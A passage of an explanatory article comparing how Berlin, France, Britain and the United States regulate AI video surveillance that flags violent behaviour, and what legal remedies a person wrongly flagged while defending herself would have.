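Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, warns that people are losing the ability to use public space anonymously. In a September interview (Kurz 2026, *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet*), she declined to comment on her office's continuing review. She listed what matters in AI video surveillance projects, including whether anonymisation works, how the system classifies the behaviour it detects, its detection rates, and the risk of discrimination. She is sceptical about making checks by her office compulsory.

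The city's interior minister, Iris Spranger, had answered similar criticism at the June hearing. She said the police would monitor only selected places, store footage for a fixed period, and not match anyone's personal data automatically. She added that blanket surveillance of the city would be illegal. Her reply addresses privacy, but the police could keep all these promises and the system could still wrongly flag someone acting in self-defence.

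At the time of the hearing, the police had not finished their data protection assessment. When asked about an independent evaluation, police president Barbara Slowik Meisel said that, as far as she knew, the police would evaluate the system themselves. She said they would have to reconsider the system if 99.9% of its alerts proved false.

Hamburg's 2023 test came close to that. Marx said it produced about 1,400 alerts, of which the police considered only 11 relevant, a precision of about 0.8%. Knopp gave a similar total of more than 1,000 irrelevant alerts, but said the Hamburg police did not consider their own figures very reliable.

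The future of Berlin's system is uncertain. The Left party and the Greens have challenged the police law in the state's constitutional court. The Left, which had promised to cut back video surveillance, won the most votes in September's election.

### France's closed list

France took the opposite approach to Berlin and published the list of events. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed trials of video analysis at large sporting, cultural and festive events, and a decree named eight things the software could look for:

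- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a prohibited area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fire

The French law's list does not include fights, so an operator could not have used the law to look for a shove, but could have used it to look for a man lying on the ground after one. The weapons entry refers to a legal list of weapons, which probably would not include an ordinary bottle.

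The law banned face recognition and other biometric processing. It also barred any decision about an individual, or any prosecution, based on an alert alone. Such a rule would help people who defend themselves wherever it applied, but an officer who watches the video can easily cite the shove instead of the alert.

The trial ended in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then used its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics to propose running the trial again until the end of 2027.

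### British proposals

Britain has no specific statute for behaviour detection. Police rely on their general common law powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law.

The Home Office's consultation on a new legal framework, which closed in February 2026, was mainly about face recognition. But it also asked about "similar technologies", including software that infers emotions or actions from people's body movements. Ministers could therefore bring violence detectors under the same rules and regulator. No law in force appears to do so yet.

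Regulating behaviour detection as well would be sensible, but rules copied from those for face recognition would miss much of the problem. A watchlist policy can require police to explain why a person is on the list, but behaviour detection can flag a woman for shoving a man on a platform without her being on any list.

### The United States

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. American courts have generally held that watching someone in a public place is not a search, and using software to analyse a few seconds of footage from a platform camera probably isn't one either.

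Courts have treated long-term tracking differently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of planes to record people's movements across the city. A behaviour detector would resemble those cases more closely if police used it to follow the woman from camera to camera after she left the station.

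The constitution gives her more protection once an officer stops her, but it does not normally restrict a private company's guards.

No general federal law governs video analytics. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, but it covers data such as fingerprints and the geometry of faces and hands, so a system that used only body posture would probably fall outside it. Seattle requires its city council to approve many surveillance technologies. New York City's police must publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use, describing how they use it and how it may affect different groups. But a state authority runs the city's subway, so that rule would not cover software the authority operated itself.

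### Getting the earlier footage

A defender first needs to save the footage from before the alert. If the woman on the platform waits until she is charged, that footage may be gone.

In Mannheim, the system automatically deletes recordings after 72 hours unless the police need them for an investigation. If someone is arrested there on a Friday evening and first speaks to a lawyer on Tuesday, it could be too late to save the footage from the stairs. Berlin keeps recordings for about a month, which gives that person much more time to request them but is worse for the privacy of everyone else who crossed the square.

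In the EU and Britain, people can ask an operator for footage of themselves. The operator usually has a month to reply, and it may have deleted the recording by then. She should therefore ask the operator immediately to preserve the footage, naming the cameras, the date, and a period that starts well before the shove. Police can restrict access to protect an investigation.

German prosecutors must look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence against her, and English police must follow reasonable lines of inquiry whether they point toward or away from the suspect. But an officer who believes a fight began with the suspect's shove may not see any reason to save footage of the five minutes before it.

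Courts do not always give a remedy for lost footage. In England, *Ebrahim* (2001) allows a court to stop a case if the loss makes a fair trial impossible or the prosecution behaved very badly, but the trial normally continues. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that losing evidence that might have helped the defendant violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. Scheduled automatic deletion would rarely count as bad faith.

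New York law gives defendants more protection. In *People v. Handy* (2013), a jail had erased video of a fight between an inmate and a deputy. The state's highest court held that a defendant who diligently asks for evidence likely to matter is entitled to an instruction that jurors may count its destruction against the prosecution. The instruction may be enough to create reasonable doubt, though it does not restore the footage of a man following her down the stairs.

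### The alert log and the score

The log could show when the alert went off, what label the operator saw and how quickly they responded. For example, it might show that the control room called the woman a suspect four seconds after the clip opened.

Berlin should have a useful record, because officers there must state why they did or did not send a patrol after each alert. In Hamburg, officers marked alerts as relevant to the police, irrelevant or technically relevant. These categories don't record who was attacking whom, and Knopp said nobody had properly defined them.

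German speed camera cases offer a precedent for getting such data. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a driver accused of speeding can in principle see measurement data that is not in the case file, if the request is timely and specific and the data could matter to the defence. A defender could make the same argument about an alert's score. But the court has since turned away complaints from drivers measured by cameras that had not stored the raw data, so the right to see data would be of little use to a defender if the police had not logged the score.

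American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court went further and ordered prosecutors to hand over details of a face recognition search, including the program's error rates. The woman's lawyer could ask for similar details only after learning of the alert.

**Trade secrets.** A vendor may refuse to disclose how its software works. New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction in 2022 although the defence had not seen the source code of the DNA software used in the case. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025, in a case about automated credit checks, that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the affected person's right to information. It is unclear how far that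 ruling would help someone flagged by software if a human had reviewed the alert.

It would usually be more useful to ask for the label, the score, the threshold and the start time of the clip than for the source code. A jury would learn more about the case from them, and a vendor would find it harder to call them secret.

### Challenging the evidence

Prosecutors may not need the alert at trial, because they can show the video. Proving that the software makes many mistakes would then do little to help the woman's defense, since she did shove the man.

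Her lawyer would do better to challenge how the clip presents the event. The lawyer could object to the word "aggressor" on the screen, ask the court to play the footage at normal speed, and point out where the recording begins. If prosecutors did rely on the score, the lawyer could argue that it measures how much the clip resembles the violent clips used to train the system and has no bearing on whether her force was lawful.

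English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing this, after faulty accounting software had helped convict hundreds of sub-postmasters. The presumption is unsuitable for a violence detector, because the detector can work as its maker intended and still mislead people about who started a fight.

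In the United States, a court can exclude evidence that police found through an unlawful stop. This would help the woman if officers searched her without good reason and found drugs. It would not normally exclude the platform video, because the camera recorded it before the stop.

### Clearing a record

Germany's federal police must stop using a suspect's data after a final acquittal or the end of the case if the decision shows that the person did not commit the act, or did not commit it unlawfully. A judgment that the woman acted in self-defence meets that condition. An acquittal based only on the court's doubt may not meet it, so missing footage could leave her with a police record even though she was acquitted.

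In England and Wales, police normally keep a record of an arrest on their national computer until the person's 100th birthday, even if prosecutors never bring a charge. The person can apply for early deletion, but the chief officer decides. New York automatically seals the official record in most cases that end in the defendant's favour, but sealing does not remove a photograph that a website has already copied.

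Berlin's police expect to train the software on alerts that officers have assessed. If an officer rightly marked the woman's shove as relevant, her movements could help teach the software what an incident looks like. That influence would be harder to erase than a police record, because deleting her name later would not change what the software had learned.

### Compensation

The main obstacle to compensation is that an officer who saw the shove may have had good grounds to arrest the woman, even if a court later finds that she was defending herself.

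Germany offers the best redress for people it has detained. People acquitted in court can usually claim compensation for time in custody without proving that an official did anything wrong. The law set the amount at €75 a day in 2020, plus financial losses. A ten-minute identity check does not qualify, and a court can refuse compensation to someone whose gross negligence caused the detention.

In England, a woman arrested after defending herself could sue the police for false imprisonment, but she would lose if they showed that the arrest was lawful. She could also claim for distress if the surveillance system's operator broke data protection law, for instance by keeping a false label beside her picture. An acquittal alone would not entitle her to compensation.

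In the United States, claims for wrongful arrest generally fail if the police had probable cause. Even if they did not, qualified immunity can protect individual officers from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Some people have still won money. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024 after a false face match led to his arrest, but he could show that he was not the man in the picture.

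**Suing the vendor.** A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it would normally exclude Berlin's current software. People can claim for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for a lost job or a night in a cell. A court may also find no defect in software that correctly reported a fight. The lawsuit by Taki Allen and his schoolmates against Omnilert may show how American courts treat a vendor whose alert was wrong.

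### Whether anyone must count the defenders

None of these jurisdictions appears to require anyone to measure how often software or its operators take a defender for the attacker.

| | Nearest duty | Why it does not cover defenders |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Accuracy and bias testing for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The draft guidelines generally leave behaviour detection out, and no duty mentions role errors |
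| Germany | Data protection assessments; evaluations in Mannheim and Berlin | Police are not bound to record who attacked whom |
| France | The 2023 law required an evaluation of the trial | The trial did not include fights |
| Britain | Public bodies must consider the effects on different groups | Defenders are not a protected group |
| United States | Some cities require impact reports or published policies | These rarely require error rates, and most places have no such rule |

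The British duty to check for bias may be the easiest to build on. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from its own duty.

The same reasoning could apply to a violence detector. In Baker and colleagues' benchmark, vision-language models recognised male victims less often than female ones. A British police force that bought software to assign roles would arguably have to check for that difference. To do so, it would first have to record which people in the footage were victims.
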